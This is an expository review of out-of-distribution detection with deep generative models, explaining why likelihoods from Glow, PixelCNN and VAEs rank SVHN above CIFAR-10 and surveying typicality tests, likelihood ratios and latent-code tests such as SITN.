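# Out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models and the role of reference data

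## Generative models, uncertainty scores and what reference data means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution, and all others are OOD. A detector scores how foreign each input is, and the system sets aside inputs that score above a threshold and accepts the rest. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related tasks. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers had mostly pursued these tasks separately despite their shared ideas.

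Out-of-distribution detection is needed because classifiers can give confident wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. A network that sorts photographs into dogs, trucks and horses must assign one of those labels even to a picture of a house number, and may do so with high confidence. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) recall in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that merely rotating a handwritten digit can produce a confident wrong answer. The concern predates deep learning. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) named novel input as an important source of error in neural networks used in industry, and studied the problem in a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

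Generative models can be used for out-of-distribution detection because they learn the distribution of their inputs, without labels, and many can estimate how probable a given image is. A low likelihood is meant to flag an out-of-distribution image, but this can fail. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the kind of image they were trained on. Most fixes since then use reference data, which here means any data beyond the plain in-distribution training set that researchers use to fit, correct or calibrate the score. This includes altered copies of the training set. Papers also call reference data background, auxiliary or context data.

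### From an image to a likelihood

The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a model assigns to it. Training usually adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training set, or a lower bound on it.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each an integer from 0 to 255. Larger images have more numbers to predict and so tend to have lower log-likelihoods, which makes raw values hard to compare. The usual solution is to report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits (logarithm to base 2) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower values mean higher likelihood. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, interpret this as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value.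 A model that treats all 256 levels as equally likely scores 8.00 bits per dimension. Their PixelCNN scored 3.14 on test images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Even a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension adds up to about 307 bits over 3,072 values, or a factor of about 2<sup>307</sup> in probability.

Some models treat pixel values as continuous and return a density, which has no upper limit. Such a model could score arbitrarily high by placing narrow spikes on the integers. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain the standard fix, which is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-density on the noisy images then cannot exceed the log-likelihood of a matching discrete model on the original images, so the two can be compared.

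PixelCNN is an autoregressive model, meaning that it predicts an image one value at a time:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The order runs row by row from the top left corner, and within each pixel from red to green to blue. For each value, the network outputs 256 probabilities, one per level, and masks in its layers block information from later values. The exact log-likelihood of an image is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the network gives to the image's actual values. Scoring is fast because the network can compute all these probabilities at once, whereas it has to generate a new image one value at a time.

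A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an equally large vector $z$, whose density is simple, typically a bell curve in every direction. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Determinants of large matrices take a lot of computation, so Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) built the flow in *Glow* from steps whose determinants are easy to compute. Each step rescales the colour channels, mixes them with an invertible matrix, and then passes half of the values through unchanged while using them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The matrix of derivatives of this last operation is triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.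 Glow's likelihood is also exact, and the model reaches 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from a short hidden code $z$ with a simple prior distribution, and a decoder network turns the code into a distribution over images. The probability of an image is then an average over all possible codes, an integral that nobody can compute for a deep decoder. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the codes that might have produced the image. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders (2019)* derives what this buys:

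$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z \mid x)\right] = \log p(x) - D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)$$

The left side can be computed by sampling. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from the true one. It is never negative, so the left side is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The divergence can vary from image to image, so ranking images by the bound may give a different order than ranking them by likelihood.

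A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed process that adds random noise to an image until only noise remains. To do this, a network estimates the direction in which the log-density rises fastest at each noise level. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe a common training objective as a reweighted version of a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the same kind of bound as in a VAE. They also show how to compute the likelihood with an ordinary differential equation, the probability-flow equation. Every such noising process has one, which moves images to noise without randomness and has the same distribution as the noising process at every moment. The likelihood of an image is computed by following the image along this equation, taking the density of the noise at the end and accounting for the change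 in volume along the way. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) identifies this as a normalizing flow in continuous time. Papers call the result an exact likelihood, though a computer has to solve the equation in finite steps and usually estimates the volume change by random sampling.

### The benchmarks and how they are scored

Experiments nearly always take one named dataset as in-distribution and another as OOD. The same few recur:

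- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: items of clothing, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 × 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-100: photographs in the same format as CIFAR-10, in a hundred classes.
- SVHN: house numbers cropped from street photographs, in colour, 32 × 32 pixels.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces.
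- LSUN: photographs of scenes, in categories such as bedrooms, towers and church exteriors.

Experimenters shrink or crop the larger photographs to fit the model. For a model of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD dataset, because it closely resembles the training data, and SVHN is a far-OOD one. Both labels are based on what a person notices in the pictures. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue that this "semantic" difference is hard to define rigorously, and prefer to treat the task as telling one source of data from another.

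The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input is scored as more foreign than a random in-distribution input. Suppose the score is bits per dimension, where higher means more foreign. Four in-distribution images get 3.1, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.9, and three OOD images get 3.5, 3.8 and 4.2. The OOD image at 3.5 scores above two of the in-distribution images, the one at 3.8 above three, and the one at 4.2 above all four. Nine of the twelve pairs are therefore ordered correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. If the two groups exchanged scores, the AUROC would be 0.25. A value below 0.5 marks a reversal, in which OOD images tend to look more typical of the training data than in-distribution images do.

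The ROC curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves across all possible values. The area under it, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC while its user still has no idea where to set the threshold.

### A threshold on density, and the constant behind it

Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs and rejecting any new input whose density falls below a threshold. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection (2020)* reports that he had some success using a model of four classes, with each input described by 16 numbers, to detect inputs from a fifth class.

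Thresholding a model's density implicitly compares it with a second density. Zhang and Wischik point out that Bishop saw the task as a choice between two hypotheses, that the input came from the in-distribution density $p_{in}$ or that it came from some other density $p_{out}$. Knowing nothing about $p_{out}$, he took it to be constant over a wide region. Dividing $p_{in}(x)$ by a constant doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so thresholding the ratio is equivalent to thresholding $p_{in}(x)$ itself.

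For digital images, the constant is the uniform distribution over pixel values, which gives every image 8 bits per dimension. The log-ratio against it, per dimension, is 8 minus the model's bits per dimension. An image at 3.4 bits therefore scores 4.6, while an image at 2.4 bits scores 5.6 and is treated as more familiar. Samples from this uniform distribution look like coloured television static, so a raw-likelihood detector is very good at telling photographs from static, but the benchmarks test how well it separates different sets of photographs.

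Whether a reference density is constant also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) raises a general objection to density scores on these grounds. An invertible change of coordinates changes the densities but not the information in the data, so even a perfect density model can rank inputs differently in different coordinates. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which a simple monotone transformation reverses which of two points has the higher density. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same volume factor, which cancels. Keeping the reference constant in the new coordinates in effect replaces it with a different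 reference distribution.

### Why the likelihood ratio is the best score

Suppose for the moment that $p_{out}$ is known. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, settles which detector to use. Among all detectors with a given false-alarm rate, none catches more OOD inputs than the one that flags an input when the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}$$

exceeds a threshold $t$.

To see why, let $A$ be the set of inputs that the ratio rule flags, and let $B$ be the set flagged by any other rule whose false-alarm rate is no higher. Inputs in both sets don't affect the comparison. Every input only in $A$ has $p_{out}(x) > t\,p_{in}(x)$, and every input only in $B$ has $p_{out}(x) \le t\,p_{in}(x)$. Adding these up, the detection rate of $A$ exceeds that of $B$ by at least $t$ times $A$'s false-alarm rate minus $B$'s. That difference is zero or more, so $B$'s detection rate is no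 higher than $A$'s. Since this holds at every false-alarm rate, the ratio's ROC curve is never below another rule's, and its AUROC is the highest possible.

Bayes' rule leads to the same ranking. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is OOD, the probability that a particular input is OOD equals

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, r(x)}}$$

which rises with $r(x)$. A different $\alpha$ moves the sensible threshold and leaves the order alone. Most papers turn the ratio over and take logarithms, which gives the likelihood ratio score: the log-likelihood under the in-distribution model minus the log-likelihood under a reference model. High values then mean familiar inputs.

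A one-dimensional example shows how much density and the density ratio can disagree. Suppose the in-distribution data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The in-distribution density is higher at 0 than at 1, so a density threshold would reject 1 first. *FLatS (2023)* uses this example and gives the ratio $r$ of OOD to in-distribution density as 10 at 0 and $10 \cdot e^{-49.5}$ at 1. An input at 1 therefore almost certainly comes from the training distribution, and an input at 0 is more likely to be OOD. Zhang and Wischik use a similar pair of distributions to distinguish outlier detection from OOD detection, which are easy to confuse. They argue that low density is a fair test for outliers, but that OOD data may not contain any.

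Järve and colleagues work out when a density threshold is still optimal. The ratio $p_{out}/p_{in}$ must depend only on $p_{in}$ and fall steadily as $p_{in}$ rises, so any two inputs with equal in-distribution density must also have equal OOD density. A uniform $p_{out}$ meets this condition. The researchers suspect that a change of coordinates could always make the OOD data uniform, but they leave the question open. Finding those coordinates would presumably require some knowledge of the OOD data.

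A deployed detector doesn't know the source of the OOD inputs it will receive. Järve and colleagues cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues showing that no method can learn from in-distribution data alone to detect every kind of OOD input perfectly. Any reference distribution is a stand-in for the unknown source, which Zhang and Wischik call an "OOD proxy". The lemma guarantees the best AUROC only if the ratio against the stand-in ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio against the true source, and it doesn't specify how to choose the stand-in.

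### Where reference data enters

The most direct way to use reference data, suggested by the likelihood ratio, is to fit a second generative model to it and subtract that model's log-likelihood from the first's. The second model is called the reference model, and the distribution it represents is the reference distribution. Anything that gives each image a code length or a relative probability implicitly defines a reference distribution, so the reference model need not be a neural network.

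Reference data can also serve as negative examples during the detector's training. The detector learns to score these images as foreign, in the hope that it will do the same for other foreign images. This method is commonly called outlier exposure, and Salehi and colleagues note that it is also called background modeling. It produces a single model, without a separate one for the foreign images. The comparison between familiar and foreign images is implicit in that model's parameters.

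Another entry point needs some explanation. Ordinary training returns a single setting of a network's parameters, although many other settings would fit the training data about as well. Bayesian statistics keeps them all in play. It begins with a prior, a distribution over settings chosen before any data arrive, and reweights each setting by how likely it makes the training data. The outcome is the posterior. From the Bayesian point of view, as Theis and colleagues put it for classifiers, the correct prediction averages over the whole posterior. For neural networks that calculation is out of reach, and researchers settle for an approximate posterior, such as a bell curve around each parameter or a handful of networks trained from different starting points. (The encoder of a VAE is an approximate posterior as well, but over the hidden code of one image, which is a separate matter.)

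Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which of these models is right, and it is usually measured by how much they disagree. Suppose five models drawn from the approximate posterior all give one image between 3.4 and 3.5 bits per dimension, while their figures for another image range from 1.9 to 3.3. The second image is more likely under every model, so a likelihood threshold would accept it, but the wide spread of its scores marks it as out-of-distribution. This method works only if the models disagree on inputs far from the training data. The training data do little to constrain the models' behaviour there, which depends on the prior and on the approximation. Some methods therefore supply reference inputs, called context points, at which they hold the posterior close to the prior.

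Reference data enters least visibly through the choice of settings. Someone has to choose a detector's threshold, and often a noise level, layer or weighting as well. Järve and colleagues, for instance, computed one of their diffusion scores at the noisiest step partly because their likelihood scores had separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs more robustly near that end. Out-of-distribution images used to make such a choice are reference data even if no model trains on them. If they come from the dataset later used for testing, the reported AUROC will overstate the method's performance.

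## Raw likelihood with no reference data: CIFAR-10 against SVHN

Nalisnick and colleagues tested raw likelihood as a detector mainly on Glow, the normalizing flow described above, which they shrank to fit on one graphics processor. The version for colour images had three blocks of eight coupling layers, which each rescale and shift half of the values. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, then computed the average bits per dimension each model gave for several kinds of image.

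| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from another dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| One constant value | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Under the CIFAR-10 model, SVHN house numbers take 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10's own test photographs. Over the 3,072 values of an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has a density around 2<sup>3300</sup> times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A plain grey image has a higher likelihood than either. Random pixels take far more than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform guess, so the detector does catch random noise.

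The whole histogram of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.105 for the same two datasets with a newer kind of flow.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in a PixelCNN and a VAE, on both pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN by a wide margin and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a modest one. The reversal does not occur when the datasets in each original pair are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10, and one trained on MNIST assigns lower likelihood to Fashion-MNIST, so the raw score works well in those cases.

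SVHN images had a slightly lower latent density than CIFAR-10 images but a clearly higher volume term in the change-of-variables formula, so the volume term seemed the obvious explanation for their higher likelihood. Removing the rescaling from the coupling layers, which left only the shifts, made the volume term the same for every image, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout the training of the ordinary Glow.

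### Variance and curvature

To see when a foreign dataset would get the higher likelihood, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference between the two average log-likelihoods. Call the training distribution $p^*$, the foreign distribution $q$ and the model's density $p$. A reversal of the averages means that

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] > 0$$

They replaced $\log p$ with a quadratic function that has the same value, slope and curvature at one central image $x_0$. Averaging over each dataset and subtracting cancels the value at $x_0$. What remains is the slope times the difference between the datasets' means, plus half the curvature times the difference between their covariance matrices $\Sigma$. If both datasets have $x_0$ as their mean, the slope term vanishes and leaves

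$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

In a constant-volume flow the volume term doesn't vary from image to image, so it has no curvature. With a bell curve of variance $\sigma^2$ as the latent density, the expression becomes

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,(V_{q,c} - V_{p^*,c})$$

Here $V_{q,c}$ is the variance of colour channel $c$ in the foreign dataset, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, and $V_{p^*,c}$ is the same sum for the training data. The number $\alpha_c$ depends only on the weights that mix the colour channels. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the three sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Substituting them gives

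$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

This cannot be negative, whatever weights the training produces. Intuitively, the log-density curves downwards from a peak, so a dataset clustered near the peak has a higher average log-density than one spread widely around it. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance.

The formula fits several other observations. Exchanging the two datasets flips the sign, which matches the one-way effect. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets, and the model trained on it gave all the others higher likelihoods than ImageNet itself. When the researchers moved the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both rose. Bomatter and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored deliberately damaged CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC of the raw likelihood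 was 0.19 for images with altered contrast and 0.20 for blurred images. Blurring mostly removes fine detail and changes the overall spread of brightness much less, so variance is probably only part of the cause.

The derivation also rests on strong assumptions. A quadratic fits $\log p$ only near $x_0$, and real photographs lie far from any average image. The means of the two datasets differ by up to almost 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some positions. The final formula treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, although neighbouring pixels in photographs don't vary independently. It also ignores that each shift in a coupling layer depends on the other half of the image, and so in effect treats the flow as linear. It covers only constant-volume flows, but the reversal also appears in ordinary Glow, PixelCNN and VAEs. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, and while it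 predicts the direction of the gap, it gives little information about its size.

### A latent density with several peaks

The sign of the formula would be the same for any latent density whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, and such a density has a single peak. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, tried latent densities with several peaks. They reason that a flow is continuous and invertible, so it can't split one connected region of latent probability into separate clusters. If the data form clusters, a band of fairly high density has to remain between them.

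They first showed this in two dimensions, with training data in two clusters and OOD points in a small patch between them. With one latent peak, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training data and nearly as high, −4.87, for the OOD points. With two latent peaks, the OOD average fell to −40.11.

For images, they trained on the trousers and sneakers of Fashion-MNIST and assigned each class to its own peak in advance. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680 under Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 under a VAE. The digits then correctly received lower likelihoods than the clothing. A Glow with one peak trained only on sneakers gave the digits an average of just 1,595, so simpler training data alone was not enough to produce this result.

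CIFAR-10 was much harder because even a single class of its photographs was too varied. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore split two classes into clusters and trained on one cluster from each. The likelihood of SVHN fell, but only slightly for Glow. The method also needs class labels or a clustering step, and it seems to require images that form a few compact, well-separated groups.

### High density in regions that hold almost no probability

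A density measures probability per unit of volume, so a region can have high density and still hold almost no probability if it is small enough. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as the cause of the reversal. For example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, yet nearly every sample lies at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from it. The density at the centre is about 2<sup>2200</sup> times the density at that distance, but the region around the centre has so little volume that samples almost never land there.

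Information theory calls the region where samples do land the typical set. For a single input it consists of every $x$ that satisfies

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples from the model, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. An input with unusually high likelihood falls outside this set just as one with unusually low likelihood does. This would explain why a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers despite the high density it gives them.

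The researchers turned the definition into a test for a batch of inputs. The test averages the negative log-likelihood over the batch, subtracts the average for the training set and flags the batch if the absolute difference exceeds a limit. To set the limit, they drew 50 random batches from held-out in-distribution images and took the 99th percentile of the differences, so the test needs no reference data.

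With the CIFAR-10 Glow, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD dataset, even when each contained 150 images. It also failed on some far-OOD data. Under a Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value. Under a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test flagged 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in the MNIST format. No one-sided or two-sided threshold on likelihood can separate two datasets with similar likelihood distributions.

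A variant of the test that measured how far the latent vectors lay from the shell worked poorly, flagging only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images. SVHN images evidently land close to the shell in Glow's latent space, and most of their extra likelihood comes from the volume term. The bell curve shows that a region can have high density and still rarely be sampled, but SVHN images do not simply sit at its centre.

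### Is the model wrong, or the score?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods of SVHN's house numbers to estimation error in the model. They consider it reasonable to assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many samples. Under this assumption, which they acknowledge is untestable, the true density of house numbers is zero and a perfect model would flag every one of them.

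A good generator can make this error with almost no drop in its average log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million in-distribution images, all equally likely, and ten thousand OOD images that never occur. Suppose a model moves 1% of the probability from the first group to the second, spread evenly. Each in-distribution image then has a probability of 0.99 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and each OOD image 10<sup>−6</sup>, so every OOD image outranks every in-distribution one. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still in-distribution, and its average log-likelihood falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With a hundred OOD images at the same probability each, the drop would be about 0.0001, and differences this small would hardly affect training.

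The Glow measurements allow a rough version of this calculation for real images. A Glow trained on SVHN gives house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, or about 6,319 bits per image, which suggests that there are at most around 2<sup>6319</sup> typical house-number images. The CIFAR-10 model gives each one a probability of about 2<sup>−7339</sup>, so together they hold at most about 2<sup>−1020</sup> of its probability. A model can therefore assign house numbers much higher likelihood than its own training images and still have no realistic chance of generating one.

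Both camps can accept that arithmetic because it concerns only the model, but they disagree about the true distribution. If house numbers have a small but positive density under that distribution, even a perfect model might rank them above photographs of frogs and trucks, and the score is at fault. If their true density is zero, a perfect model would not rank them higher, so the fault is in the trained model.

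Zhang and colleagues raise three objections to the typical-set account. One is that no detector can be perfect if the two distributions overlap. This is true but weak, because the unavoidable error could be as small as the probability that the in-distribution source assigns to house numbers. Their second objection is that, with overlap, a worse model can make a better detector. To demonstrate this, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The true model detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.96, and the imperfect copy with an AUROC of 0.98. The copy can do better because density alone is not the optimal score.

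The third objection, which seems the most damaging, concerns the choice of the typical set. Consider long strings of independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being 1. The typical set contains strings with about 75% ones and excludes the string of all ones, even though that string is the most probable. Replacing one of the typical strings with it gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability alone therefore can't justify calling the string of all ones foreign. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two-sided test works on SVHN because it corrects a known error of the models, which give some foreign images too much likelihood.

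To show that better models exist, they trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on Fashion-MNIST while penalizing high likelihood on negative examples from MNIST. The AUROC on that pair rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of the clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network could therefore represent a good solution that ordinary maximum-likelihood training had not found. The experiment shows this only for a foreign dataset chosen in advance, and it can't establish the true density of a digit.

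### A perfect density in arbitrary coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, push the objection based on coordinates to its limit. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's verdict on an object should not depend on which invertible encoding describes it. Density violates this principle about as badly as possible. Take any positive density $p$ on a convex region and any continuous score $s$ that stays above some positive number. Replace the last coordinate of each input with

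$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

and leave the others alone. This stretches space wherever $p$ is larger than $s$ and squeezes it wherever $p$ is smaller, so the density in the new coordinates is exactly $s$. Changing one coordinate out of 3,072 is enough to produce any ranking whatsoever.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any two points in two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A flow whose latent vectors are exactly Gaussian could therefore place a given out-of-distribution image near the centre, on the shell where most samples lie, or far outside it.

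Even with ordinary pixel values, a density threshold can miss the pixels that look unusual. In one of their examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the rest are shades of black. The blacks are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so a white pixel and a black pixel have the same density. A viewer would notice the white pixels at once, but a density threshold would flag one particular dark grey instead.

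Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates can't give density to a point that has none, so impossible images still rank lowest. Le Lan and Dinh answer that deep density models spread some probability everywhere, and that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images makes any two image distributions overlap. The dispute again depends on the same untestable assumption. Le Lan and Dinh's construction also applies only to continuous densities. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and an invertible recoding doesn't change those probabilities, yet PixelCNN shows the reversal too. The argument explains why density can't identify foreign images without a further assumption, but not why so many networks make the same mistake on the same datasets.

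### What the networks learn

That regularity suggests a cause the networks share. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general-purpose mappings from images to latent vectors, neither of which is specific to the training set. House numbers have smooth surfaces whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, so a flow that has learned local correlations from photographs will also assign them high likelihood. When Kirichenko and colleagues changed the coupling layers to push the flow towards the content of the images, detection improved, but Zhang and colleagues note that the likelihoods got worse. Design choices that help a model predict pixels can therefore make it a worse detector. PixelCNN has no coupling layers and still shows the reversal, so the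 coupling layers can only be one instance of a wider bias towards local detail.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) offers a later explanation that, like the typical-set account, relies on small volumes. It proposes that foreign images with high likelihood lie on low-dimensional surfaces. The density around such a surface can be very high while the total probability stays negligible, because the region has so little volume. As Bomatter and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the local dimension at each image and treats high likelihood combined with low dimension as a warning. The estimate requires the full matrix of the flow's derivatives, which is feasible for Glow but takes too much computation for the large continuous flows in use today.

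### Testing the latent code

Later work on scores from a single model includes Järve and colleagues' 2025 study of the densities of latent diffusion models. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues proposed examining the latent vector instead of the likelihood. Their method uses a continuous flow, in which a neural network gives the direction and speed at which each point moves between noise and image. Running the flow backwards turns an image into a latent vector of 3,072 values. If the image is in-distribution and the flow is accurate, these values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single image therefore supplies a large sample, so the method doesn't need a batch.

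Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), runs two checks on the vector. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with those expected from a bell curve, and detects a wrong mean, spread or shape. To look for correlations, the second check computes the power spectrum, which records the strength of each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. This ratio should be close to 1 for pure noise and higher if a pattern remains. SITN then converts each statistic to its rank among held-out in-distribution images and takes the larger rank. Since the held-out images also fix the threshold, the user can choose a false-alarm rate without OOD data.

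Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with the raw likelihood, a single-image version of the typicality test, and DoSE, the method from *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. DoSE takes an image's likelihood, latent density and volume term and checks how common each value is among the training images. The AUROC values below all come from the same three flows, each trained on a different dataset.

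| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

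SITN corrects the SVHN reversal without any reference data, which is an advance for a single-model score. Faces remain difficult for a CIFAR-10 model, with an AUROC of 0.671. Across 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, SITN had the highest mean AUROC, 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for raw likelihood, but it reached only 0.60 on altered contrast.

SITN typically fails on images with large patches of constant background. The flow does not turn these patches into proper noise, and they remain visible in the latent vector. This happens with CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers, so SITN flags some ordinary images of the kind it was trained on as highly foreign. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause.

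Le Lan and Dinh's result on exchanging two points also applies to this method. Two flows could both turn CIFAR-10 into perfect noise and still map the same SVHN image to quite different latent vectors. SITN therefore depends on the tendency of trained networks to leave visible traces of unfamiliar images in the noise. The table is good evidence that they do so for these datasets and this architecture.

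### Every detector misses something

Zhang and colleagues prove that no score for single inputs can work against every foreign distribution, even if it uses the exact in-distribution density. Their theorem is stronger in this respect than Fang and colleagues' result, which concerns what a method can learn from data.

The proof constructs, for a given score, a foreign distribution that the score cannot separate from the in-distribution source. A score reduces an image to one number, so many different images usually share the same value. The proof starts from the in-distribution source and, among images with the same score, shifts some of the probability from one group to another. This changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores. At any threshold, the detector therefore flags the same share of foreign and in-distribution inputs, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The construction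 fails only if the score almost always identifies the input uniquely.

For example, suppose the in-distribution data follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, where density depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving every point along its circle around the centre to the line where both coordinates are equal produces foreign data that are easy to distinguish on a plot. But every point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density, so a density threshold can do no better than guessing. The typicality test also fails, because it depends only on the density. For SITN, the theorem guarantees a distribution of foreign images whose scores match those of CIFAR-10.

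The theorem doesn't explain the reversal on SVHN, where the raw likelihood does much worse than guessing, or show that the distributions it constructs occur in practice. It does rule out a universal detector, because a score that improves detection of some OOD distributions must worsen detection of others. In the example, a detector designed for points on the diagonal would catch them all but be useless against points on some other line. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify which OOD distributions a detector should catch before they compare scores. A likelihood ratio makes that choice explicit in its second density.

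## Altered copies of the training data as the reference

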